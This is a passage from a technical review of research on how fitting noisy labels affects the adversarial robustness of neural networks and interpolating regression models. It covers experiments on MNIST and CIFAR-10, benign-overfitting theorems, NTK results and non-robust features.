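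The result at 0.3 is the most informative. At low noise rates, the network did not fit the flipped labels and made no mistakes on test images, with or without an attack. At higher rates, its training error dropped below the noise rate η, so it had begun to fit some of the wrong labels. Adversarial error climbed rapidly well before the network had fitted all of them, while standard error remained very low.

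The added noise makes every image different, so some function can always fit the labels. Sanyal and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that, at the lowest variance, the examples of each digit lie too close together for overfitting to be possible. Nakkiran's network fitted wrong labels on images whose pixel noise had a variance of only about 0.003. Whether a network memorizes wrong labels depends on its architecture and training as well as on the data.

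The comparison across variances also has a weakness, because a higher variance changes the images themselves as well as how easily a network can memorize them. Comparing noise rates at a single variance avoids this problem. The task is also easy, because a single direction in the data separates the two digits perfectly when all the labels are correct.

### Where the adversarial examples lie

To find out how the wrong labels caused damage, Sanyal and colleagues plotted the network's activations just before its last layer, which are its learned representation of an image. They made two-dimensional plots at several stages of training, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the points vary most.

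Once the network had fitted the noise, most adversarial examples were close to mislabeled training points. For example, a 0 that the attack had altered until the network classified it as a 1 was typically near training 0s mislabeled as 1.

Some of this closeness is unavoidable. The last layer draws a flat boundary through the representation, so all images that the network classifies as 1, including the altered 0s and the mislabeled 0s, must lie on the same side of it, whatever explains the vulnerability. The evidence that wrong labels play a role is that the altered 0s gathered around the mislabeled 0s rather than among the genuine 1s. Sanyal and colleagues support this with plots but do not report distances.

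The paper presents the plots as confirmation of its theorem, in which the adversary moves an input onto a mislabeled training point. But the attack cannot move one image onto another here, because even at the lowest variance, two noisy copies of the same 0 differ by more than the allowed 64/255 at hundreds of their 784 pixels. The altered image comes close to the mislabeled ones only in the learned representation. The plots support a similar mechanism there, but the theorem does not predict it because it is about distances between inputs.

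The order in which the network learned the examples fits this account. By iteration 20, it classified the correctly labeled training points well but had not yet fitted the mislabeled ones. It had far fewer adversarial examples then than at iteration 160, when it had fitted all the mislabeled points. Nakkiran's classifier, which was robust after one epoch, follows the same pattern. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that this is why early stopping, which other researchers had already used as a defense, can improve robustness.

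Early stopping provides less conclusive evidence than varying the noise rate, because a network's weights change in many ways between iteration 20 and iteration 160. Both tasks also have a single simple pattern and no atypical examples. On photographs, a network stopped early may have left both atypical and mislabeled images unfitted, so any gain in robustness could not be attributed solely to not fitting the wrong labels.

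Paleka and Sanyal used a small experiment to show how far the damage from a few wrong labels can extend. They drew 50 points with three coordinates. The first is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and determines the label, which is 1 when this coordinate is above 0.5. The second varies moderately around zero, and the third hardly varies. They flipped 10% of the labels and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units until it fitted every point.

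If an adversary with a budget of 0.04 can change only the first two coordinates, the wrong labels expose the inputs within 0.04 of a mislabeled point, which with five such points is at most about a tenth of all inputs. If it can change the third coordinate, it can cause an error almost everywhere, because the network predicts one class for nearly every value of the other two coordinates when the third is 0.04, and the other class when it is −0.04. This pattern appeared in all three runs. Most of the vulnerability was therefore in a direction in which the data barely vary, rather than around the mislabeled points.

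The width of the error region around a fitted wrong label matters as well as its steepness. In the doctoral thesis *Identifying and Exploiting Structures for Reliable Deep Learning*, Sanyal (2021) notes that a classifier that is smoother around such a label is more vulnerable, because the error region is wider. This is compatible with Nakkiran's explanation, because fitting an isolated wrong label requires some steepness however wide the region is.

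### Full MNIST and CIFAR-10

Sanyal and colleagues then added wrong labels to real datasets. They chose a fraction of the training images at random and gave each a random class, so the noise rate is again 0.9 times that fraction. They left the test labels unchanged.

The MNIST experiment used a network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, trained for 60 epochs. The CIFAR-10 experiment used ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19. The MNIST network was attacked with 20 steps of PGD at several ℓ∞ budgets, using a step size of 0.01, and the experiment was repeated on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, adversarial error at a given budget rose sharply with the noise rate, while standard error grew much more slowly.

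Some of the increase in adversarial error comes from standard error, because an image that the network already gets wrong counts as a success for the adversary. But standard error grows more slowly than adversarial error, so it cannot explain the whole increase. The effect is also unlikely to be peculiar to one architecture, because three architectures show it.

Paleka and Sanyal give approximate values from the DenseNet121 curves. With 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images relabeled (a noise rate of 63%), a budget of 0.001 was enough for 80% adversarial error. With 10% relabeled (a noise rate of 9%), the same error required a budget of 0.004. Seven times as much noise reduced the required budget by a factor of four. For pixel values between 0 and 1, 0.004 is about one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

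Both networks in this comparison learned from noisy labels, so it measures only the effect of adding noise beyond the first 9%. The attack may also have understated the damage. If the CIFAR-10 runs kept the step size of 0.01, every step was larger than the whole budget, and the search could do little more than move each pixel between the extremes of its allowed range.

Even so, this is strong evidence that fitted label noise can cause vulnerability in image networks. Sanyal and colleagues chose the images to relabel at random, so the mislabeled images did not differ systematically from the rest. The effect also appeared with training sets of ordinary size, where the general theorems give no guarantee. Perturbation budgets as small as 0.004 are too small to turn one photograph into another, so here too the networks' errors must have spread well beyond the mislabeled images.

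Sanyal and colleagues see this as a security threat, because someone could add wrong labels to a dataset and make the models trained on it easier to attack, with little effect on their test accuracy. A theorem by Paleka and Sanyal suggests that random flips would be nearly as effective as carefully chosen ones. It compares uniform label noise with an attacker who places the same number of mislabeled points wherever they expose the most inputs. If this attacker can expose a substantial share of inputs at perturbation budget ρ, then uniform noise very probably exposes at least half that share at budget 2ρ, if the training set with uniform noise is larger by roughly a logarithmic factor. But the theorem counts only inputs within reach of a mislabeled point. For photographs and small budgets, that share may be close to zero with either kind of noise, so the theorem does not explain the CIFAR-10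 results.

### From added noise to ordinary training data

In a thesis, Sanyal concludes from the experiments that removing label noise is necessary, though not sufficient, for an exactly fitting classifier to be robust. The experiments don't establish necessity, because they show only that particular networks became more vulnerable as they fitted more noise. Paleka and Sanyal's example on the sphere is a counterexample to the general claim that every classifier that fits noise must be vulnerable. The classifier for Nakkiran's squares that is wrong only at the mislabeled training images is another, at budgets up to 0.18.

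The other half of the conclusion is better supported because, as Sanyal and colleagues note, classifiers in practice are much more vulnerable than memorized noise alone would make them.

Adding wrong labels cannot measure how much of a model's original vulnerability came from wrong labels already in the dataset. Suppose a network has 60% adversarial error at some budget when trained on the original labels, and 80% when trained after an experimenter adds wrong labels. The added labels account for the 20-point increase, but the original 60% could come from existing wrong labels, fragile features, or the bias of the training method. To measure the effect of the existing wrong labels, an experimenter would have to remove them and train again.

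Extrapolating from the injected noise to the noise already in a dataset is also risky. The experiments used uniform noise, often at high rates, and Paleka and Sanyal found that human label noise damages robustness less than uniform noise at the same rate.

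## The case that benign overfitting fails under attack

In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding label noise raised adversarial error much faster than standard error. In linear regression, one can calculate how such a gap arises. A linear model with enough weights can fit noisy outputs exactly and still predict almost perfectly on new inputs, because the part of its weights that encodes the noise has little effect on its predictions for ordinary inputs. But an adversary can perturb an input so that this part changes the prediction a lot.

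### How a linear model absorbs noise

Suppose the training outputs are y_i = x_i^⊤θ + ε_i, where θ is the vector of true weights and the noise ε_i has mean zero and variance σ². If the model has more weights than there are training examples, many weight vectors fit every output exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest of them:

$$\hat\theta = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y,$$

where the rows of X are the n training inputs.

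The harm that the noise does to standard risk depends on how the inputs vary. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, from the strongest to the weakest. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, define two effective ranks for the directions that remain after the first k. If T_k is the total variance of those directions, the ranks are

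$$r_k=\frac{T_k}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{T_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\cdots}.$$

Both ranks measure how many directions share the remaining variance. They equal 500 if 500 directions remain and all have the same variance, but are close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. The first k* directions count as strong and the rest as weak. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, when k* is well below n, the noise adds to the standard risk an amount within constant factors of

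$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The first term is the usual cost of estimating k* weights from n examples. The second is the cost of fitting the noise with the weak directions, and it is small when many more than n of them share the variance. Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of problems benign if, as n grows,

$$\frac{r_0}{n}\to 0,\qquad \frac{k^*}{n}\to 0,\qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\to 0.$$

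The last two conditions make the noise's contribution vanish. The first keeps the total variance small compared with nλ₁. Otherwise the weak directions would absorb much of the signal along with the noise.

These requirements are hard to satisfy together, because the weak directions must be numerous and similar in variance while their total variance stays small. In a fixed infinite-dimensional space where the kth variance is k^(−a) (ln(k+1))^(−c), overfitting is benign only if a = 1 and c > 1. The requirements are much easier to satisfy when the number of dimensions is finite and grows faster than n. Then, even if the original variances fall exponentially, adding the same small variance to every direction is enough, as long as the total added is small compared with n but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard this as the more typical case. Overfitting is not benign when the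 model has just enough weights to fit the data, because with n directions of equal variance, the noise adds at least a constant amount to the risk however large n is.

### An example with 100,000 weak directions

Suppose the inputs have one strong direction with variance 1 and 100,000 weak directions with variance 1/10,000 each. The true output is the input's coordinate in the strong direction, so the true weight is 1 in that direction and 0 in all the others. There are 1,000 training examples, and the noise in their labels has variance 1.

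The total variance is 11, so r₀/n = 0.011. Without the strong direction, both effective ranks are 100,000, a hundred times the number of examples, so k* = 1 for any moderate b. The other two ratios, k*/n = 0.001 and n/R_{k*} = 0.01, are also small.

Each training input has a weak part, made up of its 100,000 weak coordinates, with a squared length of about 10. The weak parts of two different inputs are almost perpendicular, with an inner product of typically only 0.03. The model can therefore fit the noise in each output almost separately, by adding a multiple of that input's weak part to its weights:

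$$\hat\theta_{\text{weak}}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\varepsilon_i}{10}\,x_{i,\text{weak}}.$$

On training input i, this part of the weights contributes (ε_i/10) × 10 = ε_i, exactly the noise the model has to reproduce. On a fresh input, the thousand terms are small and have random signs, so they mostly cancel, leaving an error with variance n/p = 0.01, where p is the number of weak directions. The strong direction adds about 0.001. The standard risk is therefore about 0.011, even though the model has perfectly fitted noise of variance 1.

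### What the adversary gains

The squared length of the noise-fitting weights is about

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\varepsilon_i}{10}\right)^2\times 10\approx\frac{n}{10}=100,$$

compared with 1 for the true weights. Standard risk hardly registers them, because it multiplies each squared weight by the variance of its direction, here 1/10,000.

An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of ρ does best to push the input along the weight vector. For a given input, the worst squared error is

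$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\left((x+\delta)^\top\hat\theta-x^\top\theta\right)^2=\left(|x^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)|+\rho\|\hat\theta\|_2\right)^2.$$

Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error, a cross term, and ρ²‖θ̂‖². The variances do not appear in the last term. Hao and Zhang use this expansion to show that the adversarial risk is at least ℛ + ρ²𝔼‖θ̂‖² and at most twice that sum, where ℛ is the standard risk.

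With a budget of 0.1, the noise-fitting weights add 0.1² × 100 = 1 to the adversarial risk, and the cross term brings the total to about 1.2. The true function has an adversarial risk of 0.01, and a model that always predicts zero has a risk of 1. An adversary who can change each input by 3% of its typical length can therefore make a nearly perfect predictor worse than one that always predicts zero.

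A random change of the same length would shift the prediction by only about 0.003. The adversary shifts it much more because it moves the input 0.1 along a single combination of weak directions, which is ten times the standard deviation of ordinary inputs along that combination. In general, if all weak directions have variance λ, fitting the noise with them adds ρ²/λ times as much to the adversary's term as to standard risk. An adversary with a budget well below the natural variation in the weak directions would therefore do little extra harm.

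The covering theorems do not predict this failure, because they require a noisy training point within the adversary's reach. Here two inputs are typically about 4.5 apart in the weak directions alone, which is 45 times the adversary's budget. A different linear model that fits the data exactly would not help, because it would have a longer weight vector and so a larger ρ²‖θ̂‖² term. Some nonlinear functions avoid the failure, such as one that equals the true function everywhere except at the training inputs.

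Adding more weak directions does not improve robustness either if their total variance stays the same. Spreading that variance over a million directions would reduce the noise's main contribution to standard risk from 0.01 to 0.001, but the squared norm would remain about 100.

### Divergence, and the case without noise

Hao and Zhang turn this calculation into a theorem about benign overfitting in general. They assume conditions close to those of Bartlett and colleagues, true weights of finite length, and noise that is not too small:

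$$\sigma^2\gg\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i.$$

In the example, the right side is 10/1,000 = 0.01, and the noise variance is 100 times that. Their Theorem 1 shows that, for the minimum-norm interpolator and any fixed budget ρ > 0,

$$\mathcal{R}(\hat\theta)\to 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{Adv},\rho}(\hat\theta)}{\rho^2}\to\infty$$

in probability as n grows.

The proof bounds the expected squared norm from below by a constant times

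$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i},$$

which is 100 in the example, apart from the constant. The benign conditions themselves make this ratio grow. The sum in the denominator is at most λ₁r₀, and the first condition of Bartlett and colleagues makes r₀ vanishingly small compared with n. If the noise variance and λ₁ stay fixed, the ratio must tend to infinity. A small total weak variance protects the signal, but it also forces the model to use large weights to fit the noise.

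Very large models might be robust, because the law of robustness allows them to fit noise smoothly. But Hao and Zhang's theorem shows that the usual linear fit becomes steeper without limit.

The theorem describes a sequence of problems in which the input distribution can change with n. It does not imply that a particular model trained on a particular dataset is fragile. To determine whether it is, one would have to compare the noise with the total weak variance per training example, as in the ratio above.

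Noise is essential to the result. Hao and Zhang remark that, without it, the minimum-norm interpolator is

$$\hat\theta=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}X\theta,$$

the projection of the true weights onto the space spanned by the training inputs. A projection cannot lengthen a vector, so the fitted weights are never longer than the true ones, however many examples the model fits. They conclude that overfitting noise, and not overfitting as such, causes the fragility. This holds for ℓ2 perturbations of any direction, though restricting the perturbations can make even a noiseless linear fit vulnerable.

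### Whether ridge regression removes the problem

Ridge regression penalizes large weights, so it is an obvious remedy. With a penalty κ, its solution is

$$\hat\theta_\kappa=X^\top(XX^\top+n\kappa I)^{-1}y,$$

which becomes the minimum-norm interpolator when κ = 0. In the example, κ = 0.09 reduces the squared norm from about 101 to 1.8. The standard risk also falls slightly, from 0.011 to 0.009. The model now reproduces only about a tenth of the noise in each training output.

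Ridge regression works so well here because all the signal is in one strong direction. Hao and Zhang acknowledge that when the variances or the true weights fall off quickly, a model can achieve low standard and adversarial risk by keeping a few important directions and dropping the rest, but they object that practitioners rarely know which directions to keep.

Their Theorem 2 covers the harder case, in which the variances and the true weights both fall off slowly and the noise isn't large enough to drown the signal. It then shows that, for every penalty κ > 0,

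$$\frac{\mathcal{R}(\hat\theta_\kappa)}{\|\theta\|_2^2\,\mathcal{R}(\hat\theta_0)}+\frac{\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{Adv},\rho}(\hat\theta_\kappa)}{\rho^2}\to\infty.$$

A small ridge penalty leaves the weight vector too long, and a large one shrinks the signal too much. Hao and Zhang's theorem is weaker than their claim that no penalty makes both the standard and adversarial risks small. Its first term compares the standard risk of ridge regression with the interpolator's standard risk, which tends to zero. A penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded must therefore make the standard risk fall more slowly than the interpolator's, but the standard risk may still tend to zero.

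This happens in one of Hao and Zhang's examples. The ith variance is i^(−(1+1/√n)), the ith squared true weight is 1/(i log²(i+1)), and the noise variance is n^(−1/4). With a penalty of n^(−0.3), the squared norm stays bounded, and their upper bound shows that the standard risk still tends to zero. In this example, ridge regression gains robustness but learns more slowly.

### Neural tangent kernel models

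A neural network is not linear in its weights, but a very wide one can behave almost as if it were. Training then moves each weight very little from its random starting value, and a first-order expansion around the starting weights w₀ approximates the network well:

$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)^\top(w-w_0).$$

This is a linear model in which the gradient ∇_w f(w₀, x) takes the place of the input. The inner product of the gradients at two inputs,

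$$K(x,x')=\nabla_w f(w_0,x)^\top\nabla_w f(w_0,x'),$$

is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Gradient descent with small steps on this model converges to the exact fit that moves the weights the shortest distance from w₀, the counterpart of the minimum-norm interpolator.

Bartlett and colleagues pointed out that their theorem does not directly apply to such models, because the gradient features lack the independent components that it assumes. Hao and Zhang therefore prove a separate result for networks with one hidden layer. The adversary changes x rather than the gradient features, so they bound how steeply the fitted function changes with x. Under their conditions, the standard risk again tends to zero, while the adversarial risk is at least a constant times

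$$\rho^2\sigma^2\,\frac{n\sum_{j>k^*}\lambda_j}{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2},$$

which tends to infinity.

The conditions are far from ordinary practice. The inputs must have many more dimensions than there are training examples, and the network's width must grow faster than the square of the number of dimensions. Hao and Zhang show that their conditions can hold using an example with n training examples, n² dimensions and eⁿ hidden units. In that example, the lower bound grows only like n^(1/5), so raising n from 1,000 to a million increases it about fourfold.

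In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) object that Hao and Zhang's assumptions effectively turn the neural tangent kernel into a linear model. The criticism is fair, since Hao and Zhang's proof replaces the kernel matrix with a multiple of XX^⊤ plus a constant matrix and a multiple of the identity, which works because the inputs have so many dimensions. Their result extends the linear argument to the weights of a wide network, but it gives little information about networks that learn strongly nonlinear functions.

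### The least damage that exact fitting can do

Hao and Zhang study one way of fitting the data, so their results leave open whether a better interpolator would be robust. Peng and Yang answer this for smooth regression functions by finding the minimax rate, the fastest rate at which any method can guarantee its worst-case risk will fall. Without an adversary, the best rate for functions of smoothness β in d dimensions is n^(−2β/(2β+d)), whether or not the method fits the data exactly. With an adversary, their lower bound for every interpolator includes an extra term, which comes from the largest noise value within the adversary's reach.

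They also prove that the bound is tight by constructing interpolators that match it. They start from an estimator with the best possible adversarial risk and change its values only at the training inputs, so that it reproduces the noisy outputs. These isolated changes do not affect standard risk. The interpolator can also be smooth if it changes the original estimate only in neighborhoods that shrink quickly enough as n grows. The extra term is therefore the smallest increase in adversarial risk that exact fitting can cause, up to constant factors.

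Interpolation also greatly reduces the budget at which an attack starts to matter. For functions of one variable with smoothness β = 1, ignoring constants, the best estimator keeps its ordinary rate up to a budget of n^(−1/3), but the best interpolator keeps it only up to n^(−5/3). With 1,000 examples, these budgets are 0.1 and 0.00001.

Another comparison in Peng and Yang's simulation with 80 training points isolates the effect of fitting the noisy outputs more closely. They changed the smoothing method's values only at the training inputs, bringing them within about 0.9 of the noisy outputs in one version and within 0.3 in another. The noise had variance 0.5. Without an attack, all three models had the same median error, 0.072. With an adversarial budget of 0.05, the error was 0.158 for the original smoother, 0.203 for the looser fit and 0.489 for the closer fit. The closer fit tripled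 the original smoother's error, although the models differed at only 80 points. This is the clearest evidence in the paper, because comparing different methods or training times would change other things too.

A minimum-norm neural network with one hidden layer did much worse, with an error of 0.823 before the attack and 2.639 after it. Its results also varied widely between repetitions. It is a poor illustration of benign overfitting because its error before the attack was already more than ten times the smoother's.

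The curse of sample size, in which more training data makes exact fitting less robust, affects even the best interpolator. If the attack budget stays at (n/log n)^(−1/d) while the training set grows from n examples to n², or any other fixed power of n above 1, the best interpolator's adversarial risk rises from order log log n to order log n. The best achievable risk for methods that don't fit the noise falls or stays at the same order.

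In the linear example, more training data also helps the adversary, but here it does so by enlarging the noise-fitting weights, even though no training point comes within the adversary's reach. The squared norm of those weights is about n/10 for n training examples, so doubling the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 doubles the squared norm from about 100 to about 200.

Peng and Yang argue that high dimension can reduce the damage, because the training points are farther apart and the adversary reaches fewer of them. When they used all the predictors in their car data instead of two, the error under attack rose less sharply relative to standard error late in training. But the distance between training points helps only if the interpolator confines the noise to small neighborhoods around them. The minimum-norm linear model spreads the noise over the whole input space, and in the weak-directions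 example it fails under attack even in 100,001 dimensions.

### Wide networks trained for too long

Hou and colleagues ask whether ordinary training finds a robust solution when the number of dimensions is fixed and the true function is nonlinear. They assume that the function belongs to a Sobolev space of smoothness s, which means roughly that it has s derivatives whose squares have finite integrals. First they show that the best possible worst-case adversarial risk is of the order of

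$$\rho^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-\frac{2s}{2s+d}}.$$

They then study wide ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers in the neural tangent kernel regime. The networks train on unperturbed inputs with squared loss, using gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps). If s > d/2 and training stops at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), the network achieves this best possible rate. Ordinary training can therefore produce a model as robust as the problem allows, up to constant factors, if it stops before the network fits the noise.

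If training continues indefinitely, the network converges to the minimum-norm interpolator for the neural tangent kernel. If the noise is normally distributed and the attack budget ρ is large enough that nρ^d tends to infinity, this interpolator's adversarial risk is at least a constant times log(nρ^d). Hou and colleagues show that the same bound, up to constants, already holds at any training time above n^(1+6/d).

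This time can be very long. For 1,000 examples in five dimensions and a function of smoothness 3, the recommended stopping time is about 43, while the theorems guarantee damage only from about 4 million. The time is so long because the network must give different noisy outputs to almost identical inputs. The speed at which it fits the hardest part of the noise depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which Hou and colleagues prove is proportional to the distance between the two closest training inputs. The theorems do not determine how robust the network is between the two times.

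These results alone do not show that benign overfitting fails, because kernel interpolation in a fixed, low dimension can have a poor standard risk too. Hou and colleagues therefore add a case in which the overfitting is benign. In 2023 Moritz Haas and colleagues showed how to make kernel interpolation work in fixed dimension by adding a narrow spike to the kernel. The version that Hou and colleagues use is

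$$k_n(x,x')=K(x,x')+n^{-1/5}\exp\left(-n^{3/d}\|x-x'\|\right).$$

The spikes are about n^(−3/d) wide, much narrower than the typical spacing between inputs, n^(−1/d), so the fitted function can follow the true one except very close to training points, where it jumps to the noisy outputs. For very smooth true functions, its standard risk tends to zero, but after the same training time as before, its adversarial risk is again at least of the order of log(nρ^d). This is the closest fixed-dimension counterpart to Hao and Zhang's theorem. Hou and colleagues describe the risk as infinite after a finite training time, but they prove only that it grows without limit as n does, with a lower bound that is logarithmic in n.

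The experiments used exact kernel predictions for a noisy sine wave in one dimension, a synthetic problem in five dimensions, and a medical dataset with ten features. At attack budgets of 0, 0.02 and 0.05, the error first fell and then rose as training continued. Another experiment trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on ten noisy points. The early-stopped network followed the true curve smoothly, while the fully trained one had sharp peaks at the noisy points.

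Only the one-dimensional case fits Hou and colleagues' lower bound well, although they take all three rising curves as confirmation of it. In five dimensions, a budget of 0.05 gives ρ^d of about 0.0000003, so nρ^d would reach 1 only with more than 3 million examples. The error there also rose at a budget of zero, which suggests that ordinary overfitting was at least part of the cause. Hou and colleagues also tried to repair the overfitted models by averaging predictions over randomly perturbed inputs after discarding extreme values. This kept the error stable in one dimension but worked poorly on the other two problems.

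### From regression to classification

A linear classifier uses only the sign of x^⊤θ̂, so doubling all its weights changes nothing. Long weights are harmful only if the model's output is not correspondingly large. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of ρ can change the answer on an input with label y only if

$$y\,x^\top\hat\theta\le\rho\|\hat\theta\|_2.$$

The left side is the margin, the amount by which the classifier gets the input right.

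The weak-directions example becomes a classification problem if the strong coordinate is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The minimum-norm interpolator then fits training labels of 1 and −1, 5% of which have been flipped. On fresh inputs, its margin is about 0.89, with random variation of about 0.04, so it makes practically no mistakes. The norm of its weights is about 4.5, so an adversary with a budget of 0.1 can reduce the margin by only 0.45 and almost never succeeds, while one with a budget of 0.25 can reduce it by 1.1 and succeeds on practically every input.

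The true classifier, which uses only the strong coordinate, withstands any change shorter than 1. When all the training labels are correct, the minimum-norm interpolator withstands changes of length up to about 0.995. Fitting 5% wrong labels therefore reduces the distance to the nearest error by a factor of about five, with almost no effect on standard risk.

In regression, the damage grows with the square of the budget and has no upper limit, whereas in classification it can be negligible up to a certain budget and then rise abruptly to the maximum adversarial risk of 1. The divergence results therefore have no literal counterpart for classifiers, and a classifier can fit noisy labels and remain robust to sufficiently small perturbations. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can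 do this with near-optimal adversarial risk. In their data, the weak directions have roughly unit variance and the budget is at most a constant, so an ℓ2 adversary has much less advantage than in the weak-directions example.

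## The case that vulnerability needs no wrong labels

In the linear classifier with 100,000 weak directions, correcting the wrong labels restores nearly all of the lost robustness. Image networks may gain much less from clean labels, because their fragility has other possible sources. Some patterns in the data predict the class but are easy to reverse, gradient training can lead to a fragile solution even when a robust one exists, and a model's representation of its inputs can place the classes too close together.

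### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" for any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the two classes have labels 1 and −1, a feature is useful when it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right]>0.$$

An adversary can change the feature's value, so they also consider the average after the worst allowed perturbation:

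$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

A feature is robust if this second average is still positive. If it is negative, small changes can make the feature point to the wrong class, and the feature is useful but non-robust.

For example, suppose every label is correct and each input has two coordinates. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A rule that uses the sign of the first coordinate is wrong on 2.3% of inputs. The most accurate rule gives the second coordinate about 60 times as much weight as the first and makes practically no mistakes. But an adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 can make this rule wrong on practically every input, while the same budget raises the first rule's error only to 5.5%.

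More data would not help, because it would only bring the trained model closer to the most accurate rule, which is the fragile one. The example is a small case of Ilyas and colleagues' model, where each class is a Gaussian cloud. Vulnerability in that model comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The adversary's budget treats all directions alike, but in the example a change of 0.2 is tiny compared with the natural variation in the first coordinate and huge compared with that in the second. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, since people choose which changes count as small.

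### Learning from images that look mislabeled

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. They altered each training image with 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to push the network toward predicting a chosen target class, and then relabeled the image with that class. An altered dog still looks like a dog to a person, so a new label such as "cat" looks like a mistake. Finally, they trained a new network on the altered images alone and tested it on ordinary test images with their true labels.

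With randomly chosen target classes, the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and a perturbation budget of 3, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. The networks learned to recognize real cats from images that mostly showed other things, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that real cats share.

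The random version does not rule out learning from robust features, because a perturbation toward "cat" can also slightly strengthen the robust features of a cat. Ilyas and colleagues found some evidence of such learning when they made the altered images by attacking an adversarially trained network, which relies mainly on robust features. A network trained on those images still scored 25.2%.

A second version closes the loophole by always using the next class in the list as the target. Every altered dog image then has the same wrong label, so a network that learned what dogs visibly look like would mislabel dogs in the test set the same way. The new network nevertheless classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, because it often relied on the fragile features instead of the visible content. When the training images were made by attacking the adversarially trained network, accuracy was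 only 5.8%.

Fitted label noise cannot easily explain these results. Suppose the first network had memorized some dogs mislabeled "cat", and the attack made other dogs resemble them. A new network trained on the altered dogs would learn to recognize the memorized dogs, which would not help it with real cats. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) makes the same argument about overfitting in general. If attacks exploited only patterns that do not generalize, networks trained on the altered images would not generalize either.

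Nakkiran points out that the experiment also implies an attack on correctly labeled data. If someone perturbs every training image toward the next class but keeps its normal appearance and true label, the network learns to associate each class's fragile pattern with the previous class. By symmetry with the second version of the experiment, it should then give ordinary test images the previous class's label 43.7% of the time.

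Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image x, they started from a different random training image, altered it until an adversarially trained network represented it almost the same way as x, and gave it x's label. Ordinary training on this dataset produced a network with 85.4% accuracy on normal test images and 48.2% under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. The corresponding figures were 95.3% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images, and 87.7% and 0.8% for a control dataset made the same way but with an ordinary network.

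The new dataset keeps every labeling mistake in CIFAR-10, so cleaner labels cannot explain the gain. The training method did not change either, so Engstrom and colleagues reject any claim that a standard ingredient of training, such as gradient descent or a particular architecture, causes vulnerability regardless of the dataset. But training on the new dataset gave less robustness than adversarial training on the original images, which reached 82.5% accuracy against the same attack.

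If Ilyas and colleagues are right, relabeling a dataset perfectly would leave the fragile features in place, and a network trained only for accuracy would still use them. Their experiments show that networks can learn from these features and that removing them from the training data makes networks less vulnerable. The experiments do not measure how much of a network's vulnerability comes from these features.

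### How gradient training chooses a fragile network

Even when robust features are sufficient for perfect accuracy, training may not find a network that uses them robustly. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove this for two-layer ReLU networks, which have the form

$$N(x)=\sum_j v_j\max\left(0,\;w_j^\top x+b_j\right).$$

Each term in the sum is a neuron. It is active when w_j^⊤x + b_j is positive and contributes nothing otherwise. The sign of N(x) is the predicted class.

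Many such networks can fit the same training set. Earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky showed which of them gradient flow approaches under the usual classification losses, once it classifies every training example correctly. The weights keep growing, but their direction converges to a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i,$$

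where θ contains all the weights. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be the best solution. Training therefore favors networks that separate the classes with small weights. In a linear classifier without a bias term, small weights for a given margin also mean a large distance to the boundary. In a ReLU network, they need not.

Vardi and colleagues give an example with d training inputs, each on its own axis at distance √d from the origin, with half in each class. Two networks fit these inputs, both with one neuron per input. The first has weights w_j = 2x_j/d and biases b_j = −1. Each of its neurons is active on only one training input, and every other training input is √d/2 away from the region where that neuron is active. The second network has weights w_j = x_j/d and no biases. It gives the same outputs on the training inputs with smaller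 weights, so it is the better solution to the training problem.

With d = 10,000, the first network withstands any perturbation shorter than 50, while the second fails against one of length 2.8. At each training input, all the second network's other neurons are exactly at the threshold of activation. To change the output from 1 to −1, an adversary needs to activate the 5,000 neurons of the opposite class by only 0.0004 each, for a total of 2. The negative biases in the first network prevent this, but they require larger weights.

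The general theorem covers m training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another, with a fixed share in each class. Some network fits them and withstands perturbations of order √d. But in every network that satisfies the stationarity conditions, whatever its width, a single perturbation of order √(d/m), with its sign chosen for each input, changes the prediction on every training input.

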